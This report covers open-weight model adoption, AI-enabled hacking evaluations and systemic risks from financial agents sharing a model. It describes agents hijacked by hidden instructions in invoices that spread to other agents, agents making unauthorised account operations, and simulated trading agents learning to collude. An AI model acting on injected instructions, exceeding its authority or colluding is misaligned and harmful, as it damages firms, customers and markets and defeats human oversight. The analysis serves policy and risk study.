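Download counts are the easiest measure of adoption to find, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month, but a company's servers may download the same file many times, and a hosting company can serve millions of people from one copy.

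Traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models, measures actual use, at least for some users. In August 2026 an open-weight model received the most requests there for the first time, according to OpenRouter data that Mozilla collected. DeepSeek took first place from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens that month had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. These figures probably overstate the role of open-weight models in the whole market, since a firm that uses only Claude or GPT can buy access directly and has little need for OpenRouter.

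Mozilla also surveyed about 1,400 developers with the research firm SlashData. Of those using AI models, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a live product or service. When asked about problems with open models, 17% of developers cited poor performance, 27% cited the cost of hardware and computing, and 26% cited security, privacy or compliance. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, blames the shortfall on poor tooling. The survey partly supports this, but it covers developers, who are more willing than most businesses to experiment. It also does not measure how much of a firm's work goes to each kind of model.

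### Planning around the lag

A government that restricts a dangerous closed model only delays the danger, because other developers keep working towards the same capability. It might use the delay to give the model to defenders first, repair vulnerable systems or prepare emergency services. Suppose that protecting a country's hospitals takes 90 days from the closed model's release. The work would finish 40 days before an open-weight model caught up if the lag were 130 days, as it was for R1, but 26 days too late if the lag were 64 days, as it was for K3.1 Pro. Singapore took 118 days to revise its voluntary framework for agents, so even a fairly quick regulator could spend the whole delay writing guidance.

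The average lag is therefore a poor basis for a deadline. The lag for a particular dangerous ability may be longer than the average, as it has been for hacking, but it depends partly on what developers choose to publish. Moonshot cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, and a less cautious competitor might leave it in.

Restricting access to a closed model might lengthen the lag before open models match it, because rivals could not collect its outputs for distillation. No one knows how much time this would add, and it would not stop a developer that trains its models without distillation.

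A regulator can also gain time by learning of a capability earlier. Raschka measures the lag from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had the model for months by then. In the hospital example, if the closed model's developer had reported the danger 60 days before release, the 90 days of work would have ended 34 days before an open-weight model with K3.1 Pro's lag appeared.

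## Cyberattack and defence with downloadable agents

Breaking into a company's network takes skilled people hours or days, and the cost of their time has protected many firms that were not worth the effort. An agent can do part of that work for the cost of the computing it uses. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, no provider can notice the attack and close the account, so the victim may not learn of the attack until the damage is done.

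### What an attempt costs

Suppose a skilled intruder's time costs $100 an hour and an attack takes 20 hours. Each attempt then costs $2,000, and if one in a hundred succeeds, the attacks are profitable only when a success brings in more than $200,000. An agent with the same success rate that costs $85 per attempt breaks even at $8,500, so a firm the size of the invoice supplier may now be worth attacking.

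The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI puts the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while the much cheaper V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Claude model. The simulation starts with the attacker already inside the network, so these costs exclude breaking in. They also exclude turning access into money.

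The refusals trained into the open-weight models hardly impeded AISI's tests. An attacker who cannot afford the hardware to run the largest models would still have to rent access to them from a host, which could check for abuse.

### Closed and open models in tests

AISI estimates time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software tasks, but at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so the test could no longer measure its limit.

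A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times.

Open-weight models still trail closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. Before Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US government's testing centre, found that K3 on average reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a cyber test, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average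 and K3 in none.

K3 finished the simulation The Last Ones once in ten attempts. At that rate, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). On a real network, the failures would probably raise an alarm, whereas the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. But an attacker could spread the ten attempts over ten companies, so even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker.

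The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, relies on AISI's earlier results but cautions that success in these simulations does not by itself show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended target. That caution already looks a little dated, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's real systems the same month. The results for downloadable models are also dated, because K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test.

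### What worried governments about Mythos

Mythos Preview caused concern because it succeeded in simulated attacks and could also find unknown flaws in widely used software. The Bank reports that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used it to identify 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them (about 7%) to the maintainers of 281 projects. Some of the other candidates are presumably false alarms, and someone has to check each one before asking a volunteer maintainer to fix it.

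Organisations with early access to frontier models had similar results. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in the Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that usually publishes fewer than five flaws a month, published 26 in May. Frontier models had found most of them by scanning its code. One model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to Fortune's *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has already started* (2026).

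Whoever finds a software flaw can repair it or exploit it. While only selected organisations can use a model that can find flaws, most of its discoveries should go towards repair. The Bank expects this advantage for defenders to be temporary, because prices fall, open-weight models soon follow closed ones, and criminals may steal accounts or weights. It adds that an open-weight model could become dangerous before it fully catches up with closed models, because it costs less to run.

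### Misuse outside the laboratory

The clearest public case involves a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The requests had passed through Anthropic's service, so the company could describe the campaign, and it banned the accounts.

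Evidence from victims is less specific. In April 2026, thieves took almost $600 million in two attacks on cryptocurrency platforms. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, told the Miami Herald that the leap in sophistication made AI assistance highly likely. He inferred this from the quality of the work, which cannot show whether the model was open or closed. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the lawyer 이 (2026) recounts another case, described by Google in September, in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a large theft of login details in under six hours.

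Known cases probably understate the role of open-weight models, because providers can report misuse they see on their own services but have no logs from private copies. There may still be few missing cases. After the April thefts, the founder of one blockchain security company declared all of decentralised finance unsafe. By July the attacks seemed to have ebbed, according to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026).

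### Finding, fixing and installing

When someone discovers a software flaw, defenders race to fix it before attackers can exploit it. The software's maker has to confirm the flaw, then write and publish a fix, which every user has to install. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Any firm that has not installed the fix is then more exposed than before.

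Suppose attackers need 20 days after publication to prepare an attack, and a bank needs 14 days to test and install the fix. The bank has six days to spare. If agents cut the attackers' time to three days, the bank is exposed for 11 days unless it also speeds up.

An agent can help the bank find flaws, but staff still have to discard false alarms, work out which systems each flaw affects, test the fix and install it without interrupting payments. The Bank of England warns that attackers gain if AI proves more useful for finding and exploiting flaws than for this repair work. Attackers also need only one flaw that the defenders overlooked.

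Installing fixes faster can also cause more outages. If a bank installs 100 fixes a month and one in 200 causes an outage, it has one outage every two months. With 500 fixes a month, it has five every two months, and if hurried testing doubles the failure rate, it has ten. The Bank of England therefore expects more operational disruption in all three of its scenarios, even the best one, in which defenders stay ahead and the backlog of unfixed flaws remains stable. In the worst scenario, the backlog rises sharply and attackers exploit the same weakness at several firms at once.

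### Banks with the same suppliers

The Bank's middle scenario is the most instructive because the big banks defend themselves well, yet the system is still disrupted by problems at smaller suppliers, in common software components, or at telecoms and energy companies that many banks depend on. A supplier may cause disruption without being hacked, since shutting down a service as a precaution also cuts off every client.

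If ten banks each have a 2% chance of a serious break-in this year, an average of 0.2 banks will suffer one, whether they run separate systems or share one supplier. If the systems are separate and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is practically zero. If all the risk lies with the shared supplier, that chance is 2%, and the supplier would have to restore ten clients at once. Each bank's own risk assessment would look the same in both cases, so a regulator has to look across banks to see the difference.

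Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, took up this concern in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, dated 28 August. Bailey (2026) wrote that the "most immediate concern" about frontier AI for the financial system was its potential impact on cyber risk. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes his warning that it might change the "speed, scale and economics" of that risk and undermine confidence across markets, especially because so many firms depend on a few service providers. Besides his requests to governments on the release of models, Bailey asked firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal" (empty machines), which is sensible if prevention will sometimes fail.

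The "most immediate" risk is not necessarily the largest. The Financial Stability Board's summary shows that Bailey warned in the same letter that heavy borrowing to buy shares, combined with optimism about AI, could amplify a fall in markets. His letter is not independent of the Bank of England's analysis, because he is also the Bank's governor and sits on the committee that wrote its July report.

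### Who or what robbed Binance?

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day a commentator called the theft the start of a "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also blamed AI for making hacking "so much easier now" in an interview quoted in *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

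Binance's incident report of 3 November describes an attack that used mostly familiar methods over five months. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool in June. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, held several interviews and sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they began emptying the exchange's wallets with stolen credentials.

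Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, concluded that the new element was the victim's AI, not any AI the attackers used. Segal told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that "None of it required a model", referring to the other steps. Segal makes a persuasive case that the attackers could have carried out those steps without AI, but they may still have used a model to write the recruiter's messages or the malware. They destroyed tools and traces as they went, so investigators may never find out.

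Speed is also poor evidence of AI. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the launderers moved the money through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions. A co-founder of Elliptic, a firm that traces such transfers, thought this was ordinary automation under human oversight, not the work of an AI agent. The FBI attributes the theft to the North Korean group TraderTraitor; North Korea denies this. The FBI had also blamed the group for stealing $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, so the group's large thefts predate the models of 2026.

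It is also unclear whether the theft depended on the hijacked tool, because the attackers already controlled one engineer's computer and might have reached the other two by another route. Either way, limiting what an agent can access protects a firm against intruders as well as the agent's own mistakes.

The theft provides little evidence about open weights, since the known facts would be the same if no one had ever published a model. By 3 November, companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the money. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses.

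### Do open weights favour the defender?

Part of the industry's case for open weights is that they help defenders. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July signed by dozens of companies, concedes that developers lose control over weights once they release them. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that open weights let many teams look for flaws and repair them. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders may not notice when one of them fails.

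Writing for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that he agreed with much of the letter and did not want a ban. But he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it "at least as likely" to help attackers more. His main example is biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly but a defence would take years. This example applies only partly to software, because a company can distribute a fix in a day, although many users will not install it that soon.

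Software defenders have an advantage that the biological example lacks, because they know their own code, records and history better than an outsider does. Fortune published a version of this argument from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which held that defenders should win where they can deploy the tools "first and at scale". A closed provider can give its model to defenders first, but open weights reach both sides on the same day. Publishing weights therefore gives up that head start, but it also equips defenders whom closed providers leave out or refuse, as one refused Hugging Face during the July attack.

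Defenders also lose some of the advantage of knowing their own system when everyone can read its code. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money, and their code is often public. Binance found that AI is about twice as good at exploiting flaws in smart contracts as at detecting them, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Is 2x Better at Exploiting Smart Contract Flaws Than Catching Them*. The code for a bank's private systems isn't public, but banks also run a lot of open-source software.

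How much an open-weight model helps defenders therefore depends on who they are. A large bank may already have access to the best closed models, so it would gain little from a weaker open one. A small software firm might gain more if it has staff to act on what the model finds. A clinic with old equipment and no security staff won't run the model, so it gets no benefit but is still exposed to attackers who use it.

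### Evidence that could settle it

Amodei wants to answer the question by testing models before release. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not who will use it or how quickly banks will install fixes. Laboratory tests would provide better evidence if they gave the same open-weight model to both the attackers and the defenders of a network, and varied how much the defenders know and how fast they can make repairs. AISI is already adding active defences to its simulations.

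Decisive evidence would have to come from real networks. For each serious flaw, investigators could record when someone found it, when the fix came out, when firms installed the fix and when the first attack occurred. If the signatories are right, defenders should find a larger share of flaws before attackers do once a strong open-weight model is released, and smaller firms should install fixes sooner. If Amodei's worry is justified, attacks should come sooner after each fix, and the extra victims should be mostly firms that install fixes slowly.

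Comparing attacks before and after K3's release would not be enough to isolate its effect, because closed models improved in the same months. Investigators would also need to compare firms that had early access to closed models with similar firms that did not, and to identify the model attackers used whenever they recover enough of the attackers' tools. The effect could still differ between banks and clinics, which an average over all victims would hide.

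## Why agents built on the same model can fail together

Suppose 10,000 firms run invoice agents on the same model, and certain wording in a complaint makes that model pay refunds it should not. A fraudster who discovers the wording at one firm can send the same complaint to the other 9,999. This is called common exposure: many users depend on one model or supplier, so one fault affects them all. Each firm could test its own agent carefully and still not know how many others would fail on the same day.

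Shared software could make many organizations fail together even before AI agents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting systems at airlines, hospitals and banks at the same time. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cites the episode in *Agents of change* (2026) and urges authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before.

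### How many agents fail in a bad month

Bank regulators already use a formula for loans that go bad together in a recession, and Nagaraj and Lee apply the same idea to agents. Agent i fails in a given month when

√r·F + √(1 − r)·ε_i < Φ⁻¹(π)

F represents the conditions that all the agents share, such as a flaw in their model or a new attack on it, and lower values are worse. ε_i is agent i's own luck, such as which customers write to it that month. Both are random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. r, between 0 and 1, sets how much the shared conditions matter. π is the chance that any one agent fails. A draw from the bell curve has probability π of falling below Φ⁻¹(π), which is −1.88 when π = 0.03.

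Since F is the same for everyone, the share of a very large group that fails depends only on F:

share failing = Φ((Φ⁻¹(π) − √r·F) / √(1 − r))

With r = 0.55, about 0.25% of the agents fail in a typical month, when F is 0 and the expression in brackets is −1.88/0.67 = −2.80. In a month so bad that only one in 100 is worse, F is −2.33, the expression is −0.23, and about 41% fail. Across the worst 1% of months, an average of about 55% fail.

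| r | Share failing in a typical month | Share failing in a 1-in-100 month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 0.25% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 0.001% | 67% |

In every row, the share of agents that fail each month averages 3% over the long run, but a group with a high r looks safer most of the time. At r = 0.55, the share is below 3% in about four months out of five, so a regulator who studied one calm year could easily conclude that the agents were far more reliable than they are.

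If 10,000 agents fail independently, an average of 300 fail each month, with a standard deviation of about 17. In a 1-in-100 month, about 340 fail, or 3.4%. The share is 8% for 100 independent agents and 3.04% for a million, because random variation averages out more in a larger group. Adding agents that share a model averages out the ε_i but not F, so the 41% figure does not fall.

Adding agents may even make matters worse if someone is looking for a flaw to exploit. Suppose finding one costs $1 million and yields $200 per agent. With 1,000 agents, the attacker would gain $200,000 and the search isn't worthwhile, but with 100,000 agents the gain is $20 million. Nagaraj and Lee make this point about attackers whose costs do not depend on the number of victims. In the formula, π itself then rises with the number of agents.

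These parameters are also illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe calibrating them to real deployments as the central open problem. r matters enormously and is hard to estimate from calm periods. Banks had used a similar formula to value bundles of mortgages, and they learned in 2008 that borrowers defaulted together far more often than they had assumed.

The bell curve may also be the wrong shape, because a model either has an exploitable flaw or doesn't. Suppose a flaw is discovered in 2% of months and causes 90% of the agents to fail, while in other months about 1.2% fail. The average is again 3%, but the share failing in a 1-in-100 month is 90%. However, r depends on more than the model. A firm that blocks payments to recently added bank accounts may escape an attack that empties another firm's account.

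### One failure that causes others

Agents can also fail one after another. A hijacked invoice agent might send invoices with hidden instructions to its customers' agents, which then do the same to theirs. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. If R is 0.8, one failure leads to

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

failures in all, counting the first. At R = 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. Above R = 1 the sum has no limit, and a cascade can grow until it runs short of vulnerable agents. It need not. If the number of further failures varies randomly in the usual way (a Poisson distribution), about 69% of cascades at R = 1.2 still die out early.

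Suppose the hijacked agent writes to 20 others and its trick works on 6% of them, which makes R 1.2. If firms limit each agent to dealing with 10 outside agents, R falls to 0.6, and one failure leads to an average of 2.5 in total, including the first. Using different models also lowers R if the trick then works on fewer recipients. Common exposure and contagion make each other worse, since a message that fools one agent is more likely to fool another with the same weights.

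Nagaraj and Lee add that a compromised agent might persuade others instead of exploiting a technical link. Separating a firm's computer networks does little to stop this if its agents still read each other's messages. They also model agents that copy one another. Such a group can start to move together without any common fault. If each agent raises its activity by half of any rise it sees in the group, an initial increase of 1 grows to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the agents copy more closely under stress, by 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same increase grows to 5.

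### Is prevention the only remedy?

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection and repair "cannot work" against irreversible harm and that only prevention works. Prevention here means steps firms or regulators take in advance, such as removing an agent's ability to pay outside accounts or limiting how many firms depend on one model.

The conclusion rests on an explicit assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. A later chapter similarly assumes that monitoring does not affect when such an action happens. These assumptions make the conclusion nearly true by definition. If a group of agents has a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe each year, the chance over ten years is 9.6%, and the assumptions rule out any reduction from monitoring. If reviewers could stop four in five of these actions in time, the annual chance would fall to 0.2% and the ten-year chance to about 2%.

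Whether reviewers can do so depends on the payment system. A cryptocurrency transfer may be final within minutes, but a company can hold an ordinary bank transfer for several hours while a clerk checks the payee. The claim could be defended by counting this hold as prevention, since the company sets it up in advance, but prevention would then include the human review that was supposed to be useless.

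The claim is also only about whether a catastrophe happens, and monitoring can still make one smaller. Suppose a shared flaw affects 41% of 10,000 agents, and each affected agent sends one wrong $200 refund an hour to an outside account. The firms lose $820,000 an hour. If someone stops all the agents after two hours instead of ten, the firms save about $6.6 million, though they don't recover the money already sent. If the firms run downloaded weights, someone would first have to notice the pattern and persuade thousands of firms to switch off their agents.

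Nagaraj and Lee are more convincing on durability. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay a fraudster, however clever the fraudster becomes, whereas a detector needs constant improvement to keep up with attackers.

They also argue convincingly that firms have too little incentive to prevent shared failures. At R = 0.8, a measure that prevents one failure at the firm paying for it prevents five across the group. If each failure costs $100,000, the firm will spend up to $100,000 on a measure worth $500,000 to the group. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) raises a similar concern. The committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system, noted that firms deciding whether to use agents may ignore costs that fall on others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements.

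### Herding and collusion in simulated markets

In financial markets, agents can do damage together without any of them making an error. Suppose buyers of a certain bond can absorb $500 million of sales a day before its price drops sharply. A fund that sells $50 million has little effect. But if 40 funds run agents on the same model and each sells $50 million on the same day in response to the same news, sales total $2 billion and the price drops sharply. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this possibility in November about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data.

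Laboratory results are less alarming. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models play classic trading games in which people tend to follow the crowd. In a typical game, an asset is worth either $0 or $100, and each trader gets a private hint about its value that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at $50. If the first trader's hint is $100, that trader values the asset at $70 and buys, and the price rises to $70. If the second trader's hint is $0, the two hints cancel out, so the second trader should value the asset at $50 and sell, even though the first trader bought.

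The language models relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee infer that AI trading advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But instructing the models to maximise profit could make them herd in settings where following others is profitable.

The game leaves out common exposure because each trader gets an independent hint. With eleven independent hints, each right 70% of the time, most of the traders are misled in about 8% of rounds. If all eleven traders get the same hint, they are all misled in 30% of rounds. Agents that use the same model to interpret the same news are probably closer to the second case, so they can all sell together even when each relies entirely on its own judgement.

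A different worry is that agents may learn to collude. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market with informed speculators, market makers who set prices, and traders who buy and sell at random. The speculators used reinforcement learning, so they repeated whatever had earned money before. They learned to trade less aggressively and earn higher profits than they would have under competition, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

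One way they managed this was to punish rivals who traded aggressively. Suppose two traders earn $50 a round each when both hold back and $40 each when both trade aggressively, and that one who breaks ranks earns $60 for a single round. Breaking ranks gains a trader $10 once, but loses more than that if many rounds at $40 follow. Punishment works only if prices are clear enough to reveal that a rival has traded aggressively. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a second route that needs no such strategy. After some early bad results, the learning method left the speculators with a shared bias against aggressive trading. This common exposure comes from the way they learn, and a regulator would find it harder to prosecute because there is no threat or agreement to find. However, the speculators were much simpler than language models and learned by repeating the same game far more often than real traders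 could.

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a more realistic stock market for language models. It had dividends and a persistent list of buy and sell orders, which could be partly filled. The agents had different strategies, information and starting wealth, and explained their decisions in ordinary language. They consistently followed their assigned strategies. This suggests that one model can produce quite different traders if firms give it different instructions, but firms that copy the same popular instructions might lose that diversity without noticing.

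Gong proposes a framework that links such design choices to market outcomes. It includes how varied the agents are, how directly their decisions turn into trades, how concentrated their infrastructure is, and how much supervisors can see. In the terms used above, variety should lower r, and tight links between agents should raise R. Gong argues that these features matter more for the system's stability than the models' intelligence does. Only a small part of the framework has been tested, in an event study of share prices.

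### What central banks are testing

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that deep learning is unpredictable and that trading agents told only to maximise profit could collude or destabilise the market (Hall, 2024, *Monsters in the deep?*, as summarised in Regulation Tomorrow, 2024, *BoE speech monsters in the deep*). In November 2026 he repeated the warning about collusion and added that agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, the ready buyers and sellers that a market needs (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

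On 4 June 2026 the Bank joined the Deutsche Bundesbank and two centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in an experiment where language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Researchers plan to compare these agents with ones that follow fixed rules, find out what makes the language-model agents' decisions similar, and see whether they amplify stress. They will also test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. The project has not yet reported results.

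The comparison with fixed rules is useful because conventional trading programs can also sell together. Without that baseline, one could blame language models for a problem that markets already have. An even more useful test would run the same market twice with the same instructions, once with every agent on one model and once with agents on several models. The difference between the runs would give a rough measure of how much a shared model adds to r.

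Breeden has suggested exploring two remedies. Developers could build public goals into agents' objectives, for instance by penalising sales that would destabilise a market. Authorities could install a kill switch that limits or stops trading across the market if faulty models cause a collapse. The switch would interrupt a cascade, but it would also trap investors who need to sell for ordinary reasons. Some agents might also rush to sell early if they expected it to be used.

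The Bank has so far found little AI use that such a switch would need to stop. In March the Financial Policy Committee saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance or trading. Firms held back partly because they could not explain or predict what the systems would do. The committee thought this could change quickly as the technology improved.

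In October, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey that covered firms' use of agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still made. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms and had conditional autonomy at 22%. Only 2% of firms had given agents broad autonomy. These groups overlap. The percentages also count firms rather than money, so a large bank's trading agent and a small broker's filing agent could count equally.

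In its November assessment, the committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. This is a good time for regulators to measure firms' common exposure to the same models by asking which ones they use, before those functions rely heavily on agents.

### Agents that compete for something shared

Agents can leave a group worse off even when each serves its own user well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) simulated four settings in which users drew on shared resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

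Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments and 100 patients who need one each. If each patient has a separate agent that tries to book two to be safe, 50 patients get two appointments and 50 get none until someone cancels. A single agent working for all the patients would book one each, but a mistake in its booking rule would affect every patient. Separate agents make a fault less likely to affect everyone, but they also make it harder to share the appointments. The better arrangement therefore depends on whether overbooking or a shared fault is the greater danger.

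Payments between banks pose the same dilemma. Banks settle large payments one at a time from their accounts at the central bank, and each payment is final. Suppose bank A owes $10 million to B, B owes $10 million to C, and C owes $10 million to A. If A pays first, B can use that money to pay C, and C can use it to pay A, settling all three debts. If each bank waits to be paid before it pays, no debts are settled, which bankers call gridlock.

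*From prompts to payments* describes experiments in which an AI agent managed a bank's cash in a simulated system of this sort. The agent economised on cash in ways that matched the logic of real payment systems. In a separate test, it worked through a series of cash-management tasks and passed unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person. These results are encouraging for one bank, but they don't show what would happen if every bank used such an agent. Holding back cash is prudent for one bank but can cause gridlock if all banks do it at once. Similarly, if a shared model wrongly flagged the same type of payment at every bank, the queue for human review could delay the system.

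Breeden said in June that households have mostly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchases themselves. Technology firms, payment systems and shops are now trying to automate the purchase as well. The Bank is leading work on new infrastructure for UK retail payments that can handle instructions from agents. A bank receiving such an instruction needs to know which agent sent it, whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, and that the Financial Policy Committee considers liability and compensation unresolved.

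### Could agents start a bank run?

Banks can lend out most of the money customers deposit because customers rarely all want it back at once. Many customers leave savings in accounts that pay little interest because moving the money is a nuisance. An agent that watches interest rates and moves money automatically would remove that nuisance.

Federal Reserve Governor Barr warned in a speech prepared for a conference in Milan that such agents could make a bank run happen within minutes, too fast for banks and supervisors to respond as they usually do, according to 金融界's *美联储理事巴尔警告AI代理风险* (2026). Large banks had already found AI agents attempting unauthorised operations in retail accounts. Barr wants banks to verify that a customer has consented to each operation, and he wants technical limits on what agents can do.

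Suppose a bank has $10 billion of deposits and can pay out $1.5 billion at short notice. Agents control a fifth of the deposits, and four-fifths of those agents move the money after the same signal. Withdrawals come to $1.6 billion, and the bank runs out of ready cash. If agents controlled only a tenth of the deposits, withdrawals would be $0.8 billion and the bank could pay them. The danger therefore rises suddenly at a certain level of adoption, and that level is lower if the agents share a model and so respond to the signal in the same way.

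Bank runs can already happen quickly without agents. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023, and the bank expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. Most of that money was above the US deposit insurance limit. A household with insured savings has little reason to flee a failing bank, and a well-designed agent should account for this. But insurance does not discourage an agent from moving money to earn a higher interest rate, and a bank that steadily loses low-interest deposits may weaken without any panic.

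Experts interviewed by American Banker thought agents could cause a bank run but were unlikely to do so soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to depositors' inertia and to technical hurdles, such as the restrictions some banks have placed on outside agents. Inertia is a weaker safeguard over time, because a customer who would never compare savings rates might accept an agent that does so by default, and inertia would then keep the agent running.

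Banks could slow large automated transfers without banning agents. If the bank in the example delayed half of the agents' withdrawals until the next day, $0.8 billion would leave at once, and the bank would have a night to borrow against its other assets. Customers would have to accept the delay even when they had a good reason to move their money.

### Does a wider choice of models help?

Open weights let a firm choose from many more models than the few leading closed providers offer. Unlike the CrowdStrike update, a faulty new release would not reach every copy at once, and a failure at one host would not necessarily stop everyone using the model.

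Spreading firms across models makes failures smaller but more frequent. If all firms use one model, a 2% chance of a serious flaw in it this year is a 2% chance that every firm is exposed. If they divide equally among five such models with independent flaws, the chance that at least one model has a flaw rises to 9.6%, but each flaw exposes only a fifth of the firms. Smaller, more frequent failures are usually better for a financial system because it can replace a fifth of its payment services much more easily than all of them.

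The gain may be smaller than it looks, because many open-weight models descend from a few popular ones. DeepSeek built the six smaller models it released with R1 on models from Alibaba and Meta, for example. Suppose 1,000 fine-tuned models are in equally wide use, but 60% of them descend from one base model, 20% from a second, and 10% each from two others. A standard way to count the effective number of independent choices is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares:

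1 / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 2.4

The market has 1,000 models but only about as much diversity as if it had two or three equally popular ones. If a flaw in the most popular base model survives in 70% of its descendants, it reaches 42% of all users. The survival rate probably differs by flaw. Fine-tuning on a firm's letters may leave a weakness to hidden instructions in place, or it may change the model just enough to stop one particular attack. Testers could measure how often flaws survive by trying the same attacks on a base model and many of its descendants.

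Models with no common ancestor can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing randomly among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models that shared a developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Firms tend to choose accurate models for important work, so the agents doing that work may have the least diverse errors. However, the study measured wrong answers on tests rather than wrong actions such as payments, and it does not give a value of r for agents.

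Corrections to open-weight models spread slowly, so a flaw shared by agents built on one is likely to remain exploitable longer than a flaw in a closed model with the same number of users.

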